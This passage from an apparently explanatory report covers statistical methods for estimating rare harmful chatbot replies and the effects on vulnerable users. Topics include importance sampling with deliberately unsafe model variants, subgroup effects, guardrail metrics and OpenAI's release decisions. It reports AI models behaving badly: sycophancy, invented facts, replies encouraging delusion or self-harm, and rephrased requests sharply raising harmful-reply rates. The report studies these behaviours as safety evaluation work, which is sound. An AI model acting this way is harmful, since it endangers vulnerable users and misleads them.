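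A developer's choice of test cases can also exaggerate an improvement. OpenAI built its sets around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose an old and a new version each fail in 10% of situations, but in different ones. On a set built from the old version's failures, the old version would score near 0% and the new one near 100%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI also used the same guides to train the update and to judge its replies. Both choices may help explain why, for two of the three subjects, failures fell more on the hard cases than in real traffic.

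OpenAI published no sample sizes or confidence intervals for its estimates from real traffic. The 65% for mental health applies only to challenging conversations within that traffic. OpenAI reported the fall for self-harm as it introduced both the new model and other safeguards, so the model may not account for all of it. OpenAI doesn't describe either comparison as a randomized test, so changes in who used ChatGPT, or in what they wrote, could also have affected the results.

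Hard cases are most useful for checking whether a new version has become worse at handling a problem the developer already knows about. In the addendum, the October update's score for extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, while its scores in the other 12 categories rose. OpenAI doesn't give the number of extremism prompts, so readers can't tell whether the drop was due to chance. The section on replaying past conversations covers OpenAI's later test of whether hard prompts can forecast real rates.

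### Estimating rare replies to a given prompt

Oversampling finds rare cases among conversations that have already happened. In 2026, several groups applied importance sampling to language models. They deliberately made a model produce rare replies, then calculated how often it would have produced them without this intervention.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe reply thousands of times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

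To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues build an unsafe variant of the model. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add the difference to its activity as it writes, which makes harmful replies more likely. They then sample k replies from the unsafe variant and calculate

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

Here x is a reply, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write it, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe variant would. h(x) is 1 if a grader judges the reply harmful and 0 if not. The ratio p/q serves the same purpose as the weights in oversampling. If the original model would write a harmful reply one time in a million and the unsafe variant writes it one time in a hundred, each occurrence counts as 0.0001 of a harmful reply.

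For harmful replies with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, Angell and colleagues' method needed about 500 samples per prompt. The same number of ordinary samples would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, each tested on 20 leading but harmless prompts, and it reduced the number of samples more for sycophancy, which was rarer than invented facts.

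The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on how close the unsafe variant stays to the original model. If the original causes harm in a way the variant rarely does, most samples will miss it, and the few that catch it will carry very large weights. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a variant to make the event more likely, and limit how far it moves from the original when the sampling weights become unstable. They tested this on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For some of the rarest, it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for the training of the variant.

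These estimates are still rough. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in 10 million was a factor of about 16. A developer can use such estimates to distinguish a failure that happens once in a million replies from one that happens once in a billion, but not to detect whether a new version has doubled the failure rate.

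*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, which keeps the original model throughout. It pauses a batch of replies at several points while the model is writing them, copies the partial replies that seem to be heading towards harm, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the final estimate stays unbiased. On a small story-writing model, the method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling in the best settings, but some ways of grouping the partial replies made it less efficient.

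Its main advantage is that a developer can reuse the samples after widening the definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story, their reused samples gave estimates within about 14% of the reference rate. The estimate from Angell's method, which used samples from a variant built for the narrower definition, was off by 58%. Reuse matters for companies such as OpenAI, which expects its definitions of sensitive conversations to change.

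Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, find unusual replies by cutting a reply at some point and having the model rewrite the rest. They keep or reject each rewrite by a rule that favors unusual results. They tested this method on another small story-writing model, looking for stories that were very hard to read, but did not test it on safety failures.

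Grader errors limit all of these methods when the event is a harmful reply. In the formula, h(x) records the grader's decision, so the estimate approaches the probability that the grader labels a reply harmful. If the grader mislabels one in 1,000 harmless replies, no amount of sampling can establish that the true rate is one in a million. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing events whose probabilities they could verify independently, such as the appearance of particular words. It is much harder to verify whether a reply encourages a delusion.

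All four methods also hold the prompt fixed, so they help with harms that are rare because the model seldom writes the bad reply, but not with harms that are rare because few users are in crisis. If a chatbot gives harmful replies to 5% of crisis messages, a developer who has those messages can sample 400 ordinary replies and expect 20 harmful ones, without using an unsafe variant. Importance sampling becomes useful if the chatbot gives a harmful reply to only one crisis message in 100,000.

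Even then, the result applies to only one wording of the message. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without changing its meaning, and the probability of a harmful reply sometimes rose by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. To estimate how many users a failure would reach, a developer therefore has to know how people in crisis phrase their messages and how often they send them. The tests also covered only single replies. Extending them to a delusion that builds over many turns would require a model of how the user responds to each reply.

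## How can the effect on a vulnerable group be estimated separately?

Xie and colleagues describe a live test at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in which a metric fell. Analysts traced the fall to the users who viewed the most snaps. Engineers then checked how the app handles a long queue of snaps to load and found a serious performance fault. The paper also mentions a small change that raised engagement in some countries and lowered it in others.

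In each case, the analysts needed the conditional average treatment effect, which is the mean effect among users who share a trait:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

As before, Y(1) and Y(0) are a user's outcomes with the new and old versions, and E is the mean. X is a trait that the user had before the test. If X records whether someone showed signs of psychosis in the month before the test, τ(yes) is the average effect on people who did. Users in this group are also randomly assigned to the two versions, so the difference between the arms' means within the group is an unbiased estimate of τ(yes).

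### Groups named in advance

The simplest method is to define the group before the test and compare the two versions among its members. As calculated earlier, detecting a loss of half a standard deviation takes about 63 members per arm. If the group makes up 0.07% of users, each arm needs about 90,000 users.

An interaction test checks whether the effect on members of the vulnerable group differs from the effect on everyone else. *Concise Summarization of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Using Total Variation Regularized Regression* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the classic form, a regression with one term for the new version's general effect and another for its extra effect on members. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains why such tests usually lack power. Members and non-members in two arms make four cells, and the variance of the estimate is the sum of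 each cell's outcome variance divided by its size, so the smallest cell usually contributes the most noise.

If each arm has n users, a share s of them belong to the group, and outcomes vary equally in all four cells, the sum is

2σ²/(sn) + 2σ²/((1 − s)n) = (2σ²/n) × 1/(s(1 − s))

The first factor on the right is the variance of the estimated average treatment effect. An interaction estimate therefore has 4 times that variance when the group is half of all users, about 100 times when it is 1%, and about 1,430 times when it is 0.07%.

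When a group is tiny, almost all of the noise in the interaction estimate comes from the group itself. For a group that makes up 0.07% of users, detecting an interaction of half a standard deviation takes only about 60 more users per arm than detecting a loss of the same size within the group. If the group made up half of all users, detecting the interaction would take twice as many users as detecting the loss.

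The two tests can also disagree. If a new version pleases ordinary users and has no effect on people with delusions, the interaction may be significant although neither group is worse off on average. A version that harms everyone equally produces no interaction. A developer deciding whether a version is safe for a group needs to know the effect on that group. The interaction is more useful afterwards, for working out whether the cause is specific to that group.

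Groups shrink quickly when a developer combines traits. Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared two models that predict which intensive care patients will die, using about 50,650 hospital admissions and 158 patient groups defined in advance. Bonsu could calculate the required size for 156 of the groups, and only 57 of those were large enough.

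| How the group was defined | Groups with adequate power |
|---|---|
| One trait, such as a heart diagnosis | 75% |
| Two traits | 31.3% |
| Three traits | 0% |

Patients aged 80 or over with a heart diagnosis had the highest vulnerability score, but there were only 581 of them, too few to support a conclusion. Bonsu's audit compared prediction models on past records, so its percentages don't apply to a live test of chatbots.

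Finding no difference in a small group is weak evidence that none exists. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tests an audit method on artificial patient data with known disparities. It points out that an audit can find no gap because there is none, because it examined the wrong traits, or because the group was too small, and that the printed output looks the same in all three cases. In the paper's tests, whether a gap reached significance depended more on its size relative to the smallest detectable gap than on its raw size. A developer who reports "no significant harm to minors" should therefore also give the minimum detectable effect for minors.

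### Searching through many groups

Some developers don't know in advance which group to worry about, and testing many groups produces false alarms, just as testing many conversation turns does. Xie and colleagues simulated 30 groups with no true effect, and three showed a statistically significant effect.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which prevents most false alarms but misses many real effects. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2018 that live tests should instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms, using Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure. The analyst chooses the false discovery rate they will accept, q, and ranks the p-values of the m groups from smallest to largest. They then find the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most (k/m) × q and flag every group up to that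 rank.

Suppose tests on ten groups give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and five values above 0.2. The uncorrected 5% threshold flags five groups, and Bonferroni, with a threshold of 0.005, flags one. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with q at 5% flags three, because the third p-value is below its limit of 0.015 but the fourth and fifth exceed theirs of 0.020 and 0.025. With q at 20%, it flags the same five groups as the uncorrected threshold. A developer looking for harm might reasonably choose the higher rate, because a false alarm only means spending time reading more conversations.

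To get a p-value for each group, Xie and colleagues transform the outcomes. When the arms are the same size, they multiply each outcome in the new arm by 2 and each outcome in the old arm by −2, so that the expected average for a group equals its treatment effect. They then subtract the overall effect and test whether the remainder differs from zero. Like an interaction test, this finds groups that respond differently from the average, so it would not flag a group that the new version harmed as much as it harmed everyone else.

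The groups that stand out also look more extreme than they are. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019) shows that selecting results from noisy estimates biases them, especially in small samples. If a developer examines 20 separate groups with 63 members per arm, the worst-looking group will appear, on average, to do a third of a standard deviation worse with the new version, even if that version affects nobody. Repeating the test gives an unbiased estimate, but exposes more vulnerable people to a version already suspected of harm. Searching one half of the users and checking the result in the other half avoids the extra exposure, but leaves only half the sample for each step.

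Analysts who choose the groups themselves tend to look where they already expect a difference. Cai and Wang (2022), in *A Systematic Paradigm for Detecting, Surfacing, and Characterizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects (HTE)*, propose first testing whether the effect varies at all. If a new version changes everyone's outcome by the same amount, the outcomes have the same variance in both arms, so a difference in variance suggests that some users respond differently. Their method worked in simulations and on Snap's data, but it would miss the harm at issue here. A loss of half a standard deviation among 0.07% of users raises the overall variance by less than 0.02%. Detecting that would take about a billion users per arm, even if outcomes were normally distributed.

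### Groups found by an algorithm

An algorithm can also choose the groups. A causal tree divides users by one trait after another, choosing the divisions that make the treatment effect differ most between branches. The "honest" variant uses some of the data to choose the divisions and the rest to estimate the effects, so that noise doesn't appear to be a real difference between groups. A causal forest averages many such trees and gives an estimated effect for each combination of traits.

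Tree-based estimates of how effects differ between groups are hard to act on. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) notes that a causal forest doesn't produce groups that can be described, so a clinician can't easily say who benefits from a treatment. Deng and colleagues simulated a test with a few simple effects and found that a single tree predicted them well, but a reader could hardly identify them from its branches. They propose a regression that merges segments with similar effects, so that engineers would see a fault shared by several old versions of a web browser as one problem.

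The estimates may also fail to hold up on new people. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025) applied 17 methods, including causal forests, to two trials of aspirin for stroke, each with about 20,000 patients. Each method was trained on two thirds of the patients and checked on the rest. In the training data, patients predicted to be harmed by aspirin did worse with it. This pattern disappeared in the held-out data, and none of the methods passed the checks reliably. Perhaps they failed because aspirin's effect hardly varies between stroke patients, but they still reported differences. A chatbot developer who didn't check such estimates on held-out data could believe differences that aren't real.

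A trial of 20,000 people would include about 14 from a group that makes up 0.07% of users, far too few for an algorithm to learn from. An algorithm also can't divide users by a trait that nobody recorded. Algorithms are better suited to finding unexpected problems in large groups, such as users of a certain language, than to measuring harm to people with delusions.

### Shrinkage

Because estimates for small groups swing widely, analysts often pull them towards the overall mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. The adjusted estimate is

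w × (the group's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (the overall estimate), where w = v / (v + e²)

Here v is the variance of the true effects between groups, and e is the standard error of the group's own estimate. The group's own estimate gets most of the weight when it is precise, and the overall estimate gets most of it when the group's is noisy.

Suppose a developer's past tests show that true effects vary between countries and devices with a standard deviation of 0.05. A group with 63 members per arm has a standard error of about 0.18, so w, the weight on the group's own estimate, is about 7%. The worst apparent loss among the 20 unaffected groups then shrinks from a third of a standard deviation to about 0.02, much closer to the true effect of zero.

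The same formula can hide a real harm. If users with signs of psychosis lose 0.5 standard deviations while the overall average rises by 0.01, the formula puts their loss at only 0.03. Their own data would get 90% of the weight only if each arm had about 7,200 such users, which would require enrolling more than 10 million users.

The error comes from treating people with delusions as just another country when estimating the spread. If the developer had instead estimated it from earlier tests on vulnerable groups and got 0.3, w would be 74% and the adjusted loss 0.37. Most developers probably have too few such tests to estimate the spread accurately, so they should also report the unadjusted estimate and its confidence interval.

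Bonsu lists three ways to respond when an audit flags a group as high priority: collect more data, apply shrinkage as an interim measure, or restrict use of the model. For a chatbot that may harm suicidal users, shrinkage is the weakest of these because it lowers the estimate without adding information about those users.

### When the new version changes who is in the group

All these methods assume that the new version does not affect who is in the group. Developers can easily violate this assumption, because the obvious way to find people in crisis is to look for those who mention one during the test, and the new version may affect who does.

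Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, explain the problem with an imagined experiment on political arguments. Researchers assign a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll answers with an insult and makes it worse. Because the participants' own replies affect how rude the conversation becomes, the researchers can use random assignment to estimate the effect of being given the rude chatbot, but not the effect of having a rude conversation.

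The same thing happens when one chatbot invites people to talk about their troubles and another doesn't. In the invented example below, 1,000 users of the old version disclose a crisis, 200 of them in acute danger and 800 in milder distress. The old version gives a harmful reply to 30% of those in acute danger and 5% of those in milder distress. A warmer version leads 1,000 more people in milder distress to disclose, but gives a harmful reply to a larger share of each group (40% and 6%). A colder version discourages disclosure and gives a harmful reply to 15% of those who still disclose.

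| | Old version | Warmer version | Colder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the arm | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Users who disclose a crisis | 1,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Users who disclose and get a harmful reply | 100 | 188 | 60 |
| As a share of users who disclose | 10% | 9.4% | 15% |
| As a share of all users in the arm | 0.10% | 0.19% | 0.06% |

Among users who disclose, the warmer version looks slightly safer than the old one, although it is worse both for people in acute danger and for people in milder distress. The colder version looks much safer among all users, although its replies are worse and 600 fewer people mention their crisis. A developer who looked at only one of these rates would approve a version worse than the old one. The developer should also compare between arms how many people disclose, because that number is itself an outcome of the test.

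One remedy is to define the group by what users wrote before the test, when everyone had the old version. The two arms then contain the same kinds of people, whatever the new version does to their later conversations. But this leaves out new users and anyone whose first crisis comes during the test, and it includes people who have recovered. If only 30% of those flagged last month would have been affected this month, the average effect falls to 30% of its size and the test needs 11 times as many group members, about 700 per arm instead of 63.

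Another remedy is to define the group by each user's first qualifying message, provided that users have had the same experience in both arms until then. *E-TRIALS* (2025) did this in two experiments on homework help in an online tutoring system, analyzing only students who had asked for help. This would normally risk bias, but students could not know which kind of help they would get before they first pressed "Get Help", so the same students would have pressed it in either arm.

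In an ordinary chatbot test, users in each arm get a different version from the first reply. The developer could count only users whose first message in the test mentions a crisis, but most people probably take longer to bring it up. Alternatively, the developer could keep everyone on the old version until a detector flags a qualifying message, then switch users in the new arm to the new version. All of a user's activity after the flagged message should count, including days without another crisis, as in the user-triggered analysis that Chen and colleagues at LinkedIn describe.

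This second design also meets a condition that *Zero to Hero* (2021) gives for tests restricted to users who reach a certain point in a product, which is that no other users can be affected. However, the design measures only how the new version responds once a crisis is visible. It would miss the harm from a version that slowly talks people into a delusion, because users would have spent the weeks before the crisis with the old version. The design also gives an unproven model to people when they are most at risk.

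Whichever definition the developer uses, the analysis should keep every member in their assigned arm, even if they stop using the chatbot. If a harmful version drives away a third of the vulnerable users, those who stay may be the ones it suits. Users who leave produce no more conversations to grade, so the developer should report departures as an outcome alongside the rate of harmful replies.

### Bounds on the number of people harmed

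Even for a well-defined group, a test estimates only the average effect, which can conceal harm to some members. In an example from *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022), half the users shown each version click. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of all users start clicking and the other half stop. A randomized test can't distinguish these cases because, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, it doesn't show what each user would have done with the other version.

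It can set limits, however. Count a person as harmed if they would have had a good outcome with the old version and a bad one with the new. If a share μ₀ of users have a good outcome with the old version and μ₁ with the new, then

- at least max(μ₀ − μ₁, 0) of users are harmed, and
- at most min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁) are harmed.

The lower limit is the net loss, or zero if there is none. The upper limit holds because anyone who is harmed must have a good outcome under the old version and a bad one under the new version. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits these simple limits to Gadbury and colleagues (2004). Kallus showed how to tighten them by calculating them separately for each kind of user and then averaging.

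Suppose 90% of users feel no worse after a month with the old version and 92% feel no worse with the new one. Despite the better average, the new version may have harmed anywhere from 0% to 8% of users. Now suppose the developer divides users by whether they had shown signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts before the test. The group with these signs is unrealistically large here to keep the numbers simple.

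| | Share of users | Good outcome, old version | Good outcome, new version | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier signs | 10% | 90% | 65% | 25% to 35% |
| No earlier signs | 90% | 90% | 95% | 0% to 5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 90% | 92% | 2.5% to 8% |

The averages for everyone are the same as before, but the new version must have harmed at least 2.5% of users, and that minimum comes entirely from the group with earlier signs. More data would not narrow the range further without another trait to divide people by. Kallus proves that data can give the exact share of users harmed only when, for each kind of user, the outcome is certain under at least one of the versions.

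For a rare harm, the upper limit on the share of users newly harmed is the new version's harm rate. If both versions give a harmful reply to 5 users in 100,000 each week, the average effect is zero, but between 0 and 5 users in 100,000 are newly harmed. On a service with 900 million weekly users, up to 45,000 people could receive a harmful reply only from the new version, and an equal number only from the old one. Because chatbot replies are partly random, some of this turnover would occur even between two copies of the same model. The limits are more informative for outcomes that reflect a lasting change in a person.

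### Groups the developer cannot observe

A conditional effect applies only to the people the developer can identify. Most companies don't know their users' diagnoses, and many people with a psychotic illness may be undiagnosed. The estimate also leaves out vulnerable users a detector misses, such as those who use the chatbot only for work.

Questionnaires can identify some vulnerable users. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with three companion or general-purpose chatbots and grouped users by their answers to questionnaires on depression, anxiety and loneliness. GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions of users with high psychological risk. Chu and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, and only 110 people in the study used GPT-4.1. The study measured risk before the conversations, so the chatbots' replies could not have affected who was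 in the high-risk group. However, a questionnaire covers only people who agree to fill it in.

Misjudging users' ages can make the harm to minors look smaller. Suppose 5% of users are minors, and a system that estimates age finds 80% of them but also mistakes 3% of adults for minors. About 42% of the users it flags are then adults. If the new version harms only minors, the average harm among flagged users is about 58% of the average harm among minors, and the test needs almost three times as many flagged users as it would if they were all minors. The other 20% of minors are counted as adults.

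OpenAI now moves ChatGPT users it judges to be minors to a separate version, so the minors left in a test of the adult version are mostly those its system mistook for adults. OpenAI can't use its own age labels to estimate the effect on them, and they may differ from other teenagers, for instance because they lied about their age or write like adults.

Privacy law limits what a developer may infer about users. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to process health data only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent, and a label like "possible psychosis" attached to an account would probably count as health data. A company that grades replies during a test and keeps only the totals for each arm retains little information about individual users. Defining the group by earlier behavior is more intrusive, because the company must keep a list of people it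 suspects of being ill, at least until the test ends. Asking for consent would make the list easier to justify, but people with delusions about surveillance would probably be among the least likely to agree.

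## How do guardrail metrics decide whether a model is released?

Before a live test begins, a developer can list the harms that a new version must not make worse and decide which results would stop its release. A deterioration test blocks the release only if the data show that the new version is worse. A non-inferiority test allows the release only if the data rule out that the new version is worse by more than a set margin. A small live test usually can't show either for a rare harm, so most versions pass the deterioration test and many fail the non-inferiority test, whether or not they are safe.

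### The same data under both tests

Suppose the old version gives 5 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, the new version gives 10, and graders read 100,000 turns from each arm. The standard error of the difference is about 3.9 per 100,000. A deterioration test checks only whether the new version is worse. With a one-sided false alarm rate of 5%, it raises an alarm when the observed gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 6.4 per 100,000. The true gap is only 5, so the alarm goes off 36% of the time. The other 64% of the time, the developer sees no significant deterioration and releases a version that gives twice as many harmful replies.

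The non-inferiority test assumes that the new version is worse by the whole margin unless the data show otherwise. If the margin is a doubling, the upper end of the confidence interval for the gap must lie below 5 per 100,000. With 100,000 turns per arm, the new version has to look slightly better than the old one to pass. A version exactly as safe as the old one passes only 47% of the time.

| Chance that the version passes | 100,000 turns per arm | 500,000 turns per arm |
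|---|---|---|
| Deterioration test, equally safe version | 95% | 95% |
| Deterioration test, version that doubles the harm | 64% | 11% |
| Non-inferiority test, equally safe version | 47% | 97% |
| Non-inferiority test, version that doubles the harm | 5% | 5% |

A developer who grades less is more likely to get a harmful version through a deterioration test, but under a non-inferiority test it mostly delays its own safe versions. The non-inferiority test therefore gives developers a reason to grade more, while the deterioration test gives them a reason to grade less.

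If the old version's harm rate is p and the margin is m, an equally safe version has an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test when each arm has

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p / m²

graded turns. The table applies this to a rate of 5 per 100,000. The last column assumes, as before, that 900 million users each receive ten replies a week.

| Margin | Graded turns per arm | Extra harmful replies a week at the margin |
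|---|---|---|
| 100% (a doubling) | 247,000 | 450,000 |
| 50% | 990,000 | 225,000 |
| 10% | 24.7 million | 45,000 |

At five cents per grade, both arms together would cost about $25,000 for the widest margin and $2.5 million for the narrowest.

### Spotify's decision rule

A release decision usually depends on several measures at once. Schultzberg and colleagues set out the rule that Spotify's testing platform uses to recommend whether to release a change. It recommends release if and only if

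- at least one success metric, which the change is meant to improve, is significantly better;
- every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test;
- no success, guardrail or other monitored metric is significantly worse; and
- no check on the test itself fails, such as the check that each arm received its intended share of users.

The rule applies the Bonferroni correction to the success metrics because each additional one gives a useless change another chance to appear effective. Guardrail metrics don't need this correction, because a harmful change has to pass all of them to be released.

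Each added guardrail is another chance for a good change to fail. If ten guardrails are independent and each has 80% power, a new version that is as safe as the current one passes all ten only 11% of the time. With three such guardrails, for self-harm, psychosis and emotional reliance, a chatbot developer would hold back about half of its equally safe versions.

The remedy is to divide the 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good change among the guardrails and the success metrics, which count together as one. With three guardrails, each metric needs 95% power, which raises the required sample from 247,000 turns per arm to about 433,000. Deterioration tests and quality checks raise it a little further. In the researchers' simulation, with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, the rule released a good change 26% of the time without corrections and 86% with them.

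Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that finding no significant deterioration in a metric is not evidence that it hasn't deteriorated. They use deterioration tests on success metrics because nobody has to choose a margin and the company still catches large declines. That compromise is reasonable for minutes of music, where a missed decline does little harm, but poor for replies to suicidal users.

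They also observe that teams avoid making a metric a guardrail when it would require too large a sample. For a chatbot, this would exclude the rarest harms first. If a team still considers an excluded metric when deciding whether to release, that metric can lead to a wrong decision, and the team no longer controls that risk.

### Choosing a margin

A percentage margin doesn't show how many people a decision affects, whether it sounds strict, like 10%, or reckless, like 100%. The developer could start from the number of extra harmful replies it would tolerate. That number is the margin multiplied by traffic and by the time it would take to notice the problem and restore the old version. At the traffic assumed above, a doubling of the rate of harmful replies that lasts three days would produce about 190,000 extra harmful replies.

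The margin also has to reflect severity. Suppose, for illustration, that one harmful reply in 100,000 contributes to a death. A version at the 100% margin would contribute to 4.5 more deaths a week, and a version at the 10% margin to about one more every two weeks. Nobody knows the real rate, and it must differ greatly between a reply that leaves out a helpline and one that encourages suicide. A developer could set a separate, narrower margin for the worst replies, but these are rarer. If they are a tenth of all harmful replies, ruling out even a doubling takes 2.5 million turns per arm.

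The developer should fix the margin before seeing results, or it can pick one that the new version meets. Even a margin fixed in advance may be too wide. If a new version raises the harm rate by 50% and graders read two million turns per arm, the new version will usually pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 100% and also show a significant deterioration in a separate test. Spotify applies both tests to every guardrail partly for this reason, and under its rule the deterioration would block the release.

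A developer who can't afford enough grading can still catch more harm by accepting more false alarms. If the deterioration test with 100,000 turns per arm allowed a false alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, it would detect a doubling 67% of the time instead of 36%. If 10 of every 100 candidate versions doubled the harm, the looser threshold would catch about three more of those ten and wrongly flag about 13 more of the 90 safe ones. That trade is worth making if releasing a harmful version is more than about four times as bad as delaying a safe one. A delay may mean only a few more days of grading, so for self-harm the looser threshold seems clearly better.

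In a non-inferiority test, the 5% significance level is the chance of releasing a version that is worse by exactly the margin, so raising it would let more harmful versions through. A developer willing to hold back more safe versions would accept lower power instead. With about 108,000 turns per arm, the test would still release only 5% of versions that double the harm, but it would hold back half of the safe ones.

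### Checking results during a gradual rollout

Developers often release a new version to a small share of users and then expand it in stages. At 1% of the traffic assumed above, a version that doubles the harm adds about 640 harmful replies a day, compared with 64,000 at full traffic. The 1% stage still produces about 13 million turns a day, far more than graders need to rule out a doubling, so the developer loses little by finishing the grading before expanding the rollout.

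*Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual ways to keep repeated checks from raising the false alarm rate. Clinical trials with scheduled checks often use the O'Brien-Fleming method, which requires very strong evidence to stop early and less towards the end. With a single check halfway through, a one-sided test stops then only if the gap exceeds 2.37 standard errors instead of 1.645. Online companies, which receive data continuously, tend to prefer sequential tests that remain valid however often they check.

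Early checks are better at detecting large increases in harm than small ones. In a test planned for 100,000 turns per arm, a halfway check using the O'Brien-Fleming threshold would almost always detect a tenfold rise in harm from 5 per 100,000 turns, but would detect a doubling less than one time in ten. Early checks also can't detect dependence on the chatbot that takes weeks to develop.

A developer can check for deterioration as often as it likes without making a harmful release more likely, because these checks can only stop a release. But releasing a version on the first day it passes a daily non-inferiority test would make a harmful release more likely, because a harmful version would get a new chance to pass each day. The Spotify simulation avoided this by checking for deterioration ten times during the test and testing non-inferiority only once, at the end.

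### When a new version harms only one group

Adam and colleagues showed that ordinary stopping rules often fail to stop trials that harm a minority of participants. They simulated a trial with 2,000 participants and one check halfway through, in which the treatment harmed 10% of participants and had no effect on the rest. Even when the treatment worsened the harmed group's outcome by a full standard deviation, the usual test, applied to all participants together, stopped the trial less than 20% of the time.

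Their method, CLASH, first uses the data collected so far to estimate, from each participant's recorded traits, how much the treatment harms people like them. It converts the estimate into a weight between 0 and 1:

w = 1 − Φ((δ − h) / e)

Here h is the estimated harm, e is its standard error, δ is the smallest harm worth detecting and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With δ = 0.1 and e = 0.1, a participant with an estimated harm of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.98, and one with an estimated harm of zero gets 0.16. CLASH then runs an ordinary stopping test in which each participant counts in proportion to this weight. It estimates each participant's harm without using that participant's own outcome. Otherwise people who had bad outcomes by chance would get high weights, and the method would stop harmless trials.

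In simulated trials where the treatment harmed one eighth of the 4,000 participants, CLASH stopped the trial much more often than the ordinary test did. When the harm was large, it did as well as a test that was given the harmed group in advance. When the treatment was harmless, CLASH stopped trials no more often than the ordinary test did.

Adam and colleagues also applied CLASH to a technology company's 2022 experiment, which tested a software update on 500,000 people in eight regions. The update made one region's experience much worse, made three slightly worse and improved two. With a check after every 20,000 participants, CLASH would have stopped the experiment at 40,000 participants, while the ordinary test would have stopped it at 60,000. The update was also harmful on average, so CLASH would have spared only about 10,000 people from it.

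CLASH needs a reasonable number of people from the harmed group. It struggled in simulated trials of 200 people, where each check had data on only 10 to 20 of them. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a chatbot trial would need over 700,000 participants to include 500 people with signs of psychosis, the size of the harmed group in the successful simulations. If noise left ordinary users with an average weight of just 1%, together they would still outweigh the people with psychosis by 14 to 1. The method also depends on recorded traits that predict who is harmed, and delusions are not as easy to record as a user's region.

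A developer who already knows which group to worry about can run a stopping test on that group alone, without CLASH's weights. CLASH is more useful for unforeseen harms in fairly large groups.

Adam and colleagues want the company, rather than the method, to make the decision. The company might stop the test for everyone, stop it only for the harmed group, or continue if the benefit is much greater than the harm. A chatbot developer could move the affected users back to the old version, but would then have to reweight the remaining data to estimate the overall effect, because users in that group would no longer be randomly assigned.

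### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

When OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, good ratings in the live test outweighed the testers' doubts. In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so based on indirect measures or testers' judgment, even when live tests looked good. It also planned to try some versions first with users who volunteered to give feedback.

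In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. It scores new models on sets of difficult conversations because problematic conversations are too rare in real use for live measurements to be enough. Neither of its announcements about these tests gave a score that would block a launch.

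OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows how the company applied the new tests two weeks later. A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI had graded replies to sensitive conversations during its live tests, and warned that the tests were small and failures very rare, which gave "wide error bars". GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance in the tests on difficult conversations, and it also did worse in the live test, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released it and said it would investigate further.

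That decision is hard to reconcile with the promise to block launches on imperfect evidence, since two separate measurements pointed the same way. OpenAI noted that GPT-5.1 Instant still performed better than the August version, and a slight decline on one measure may not justify withholding a model that improves on others. The company also keeps measuring after launch, when it has far more data, but by then all users are exposed. These later estimates would be easiest to interpret if a small random group stayed on the old version for comparison, but OpenAI doesn't say whether one does.

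### What the 2026 system cards report

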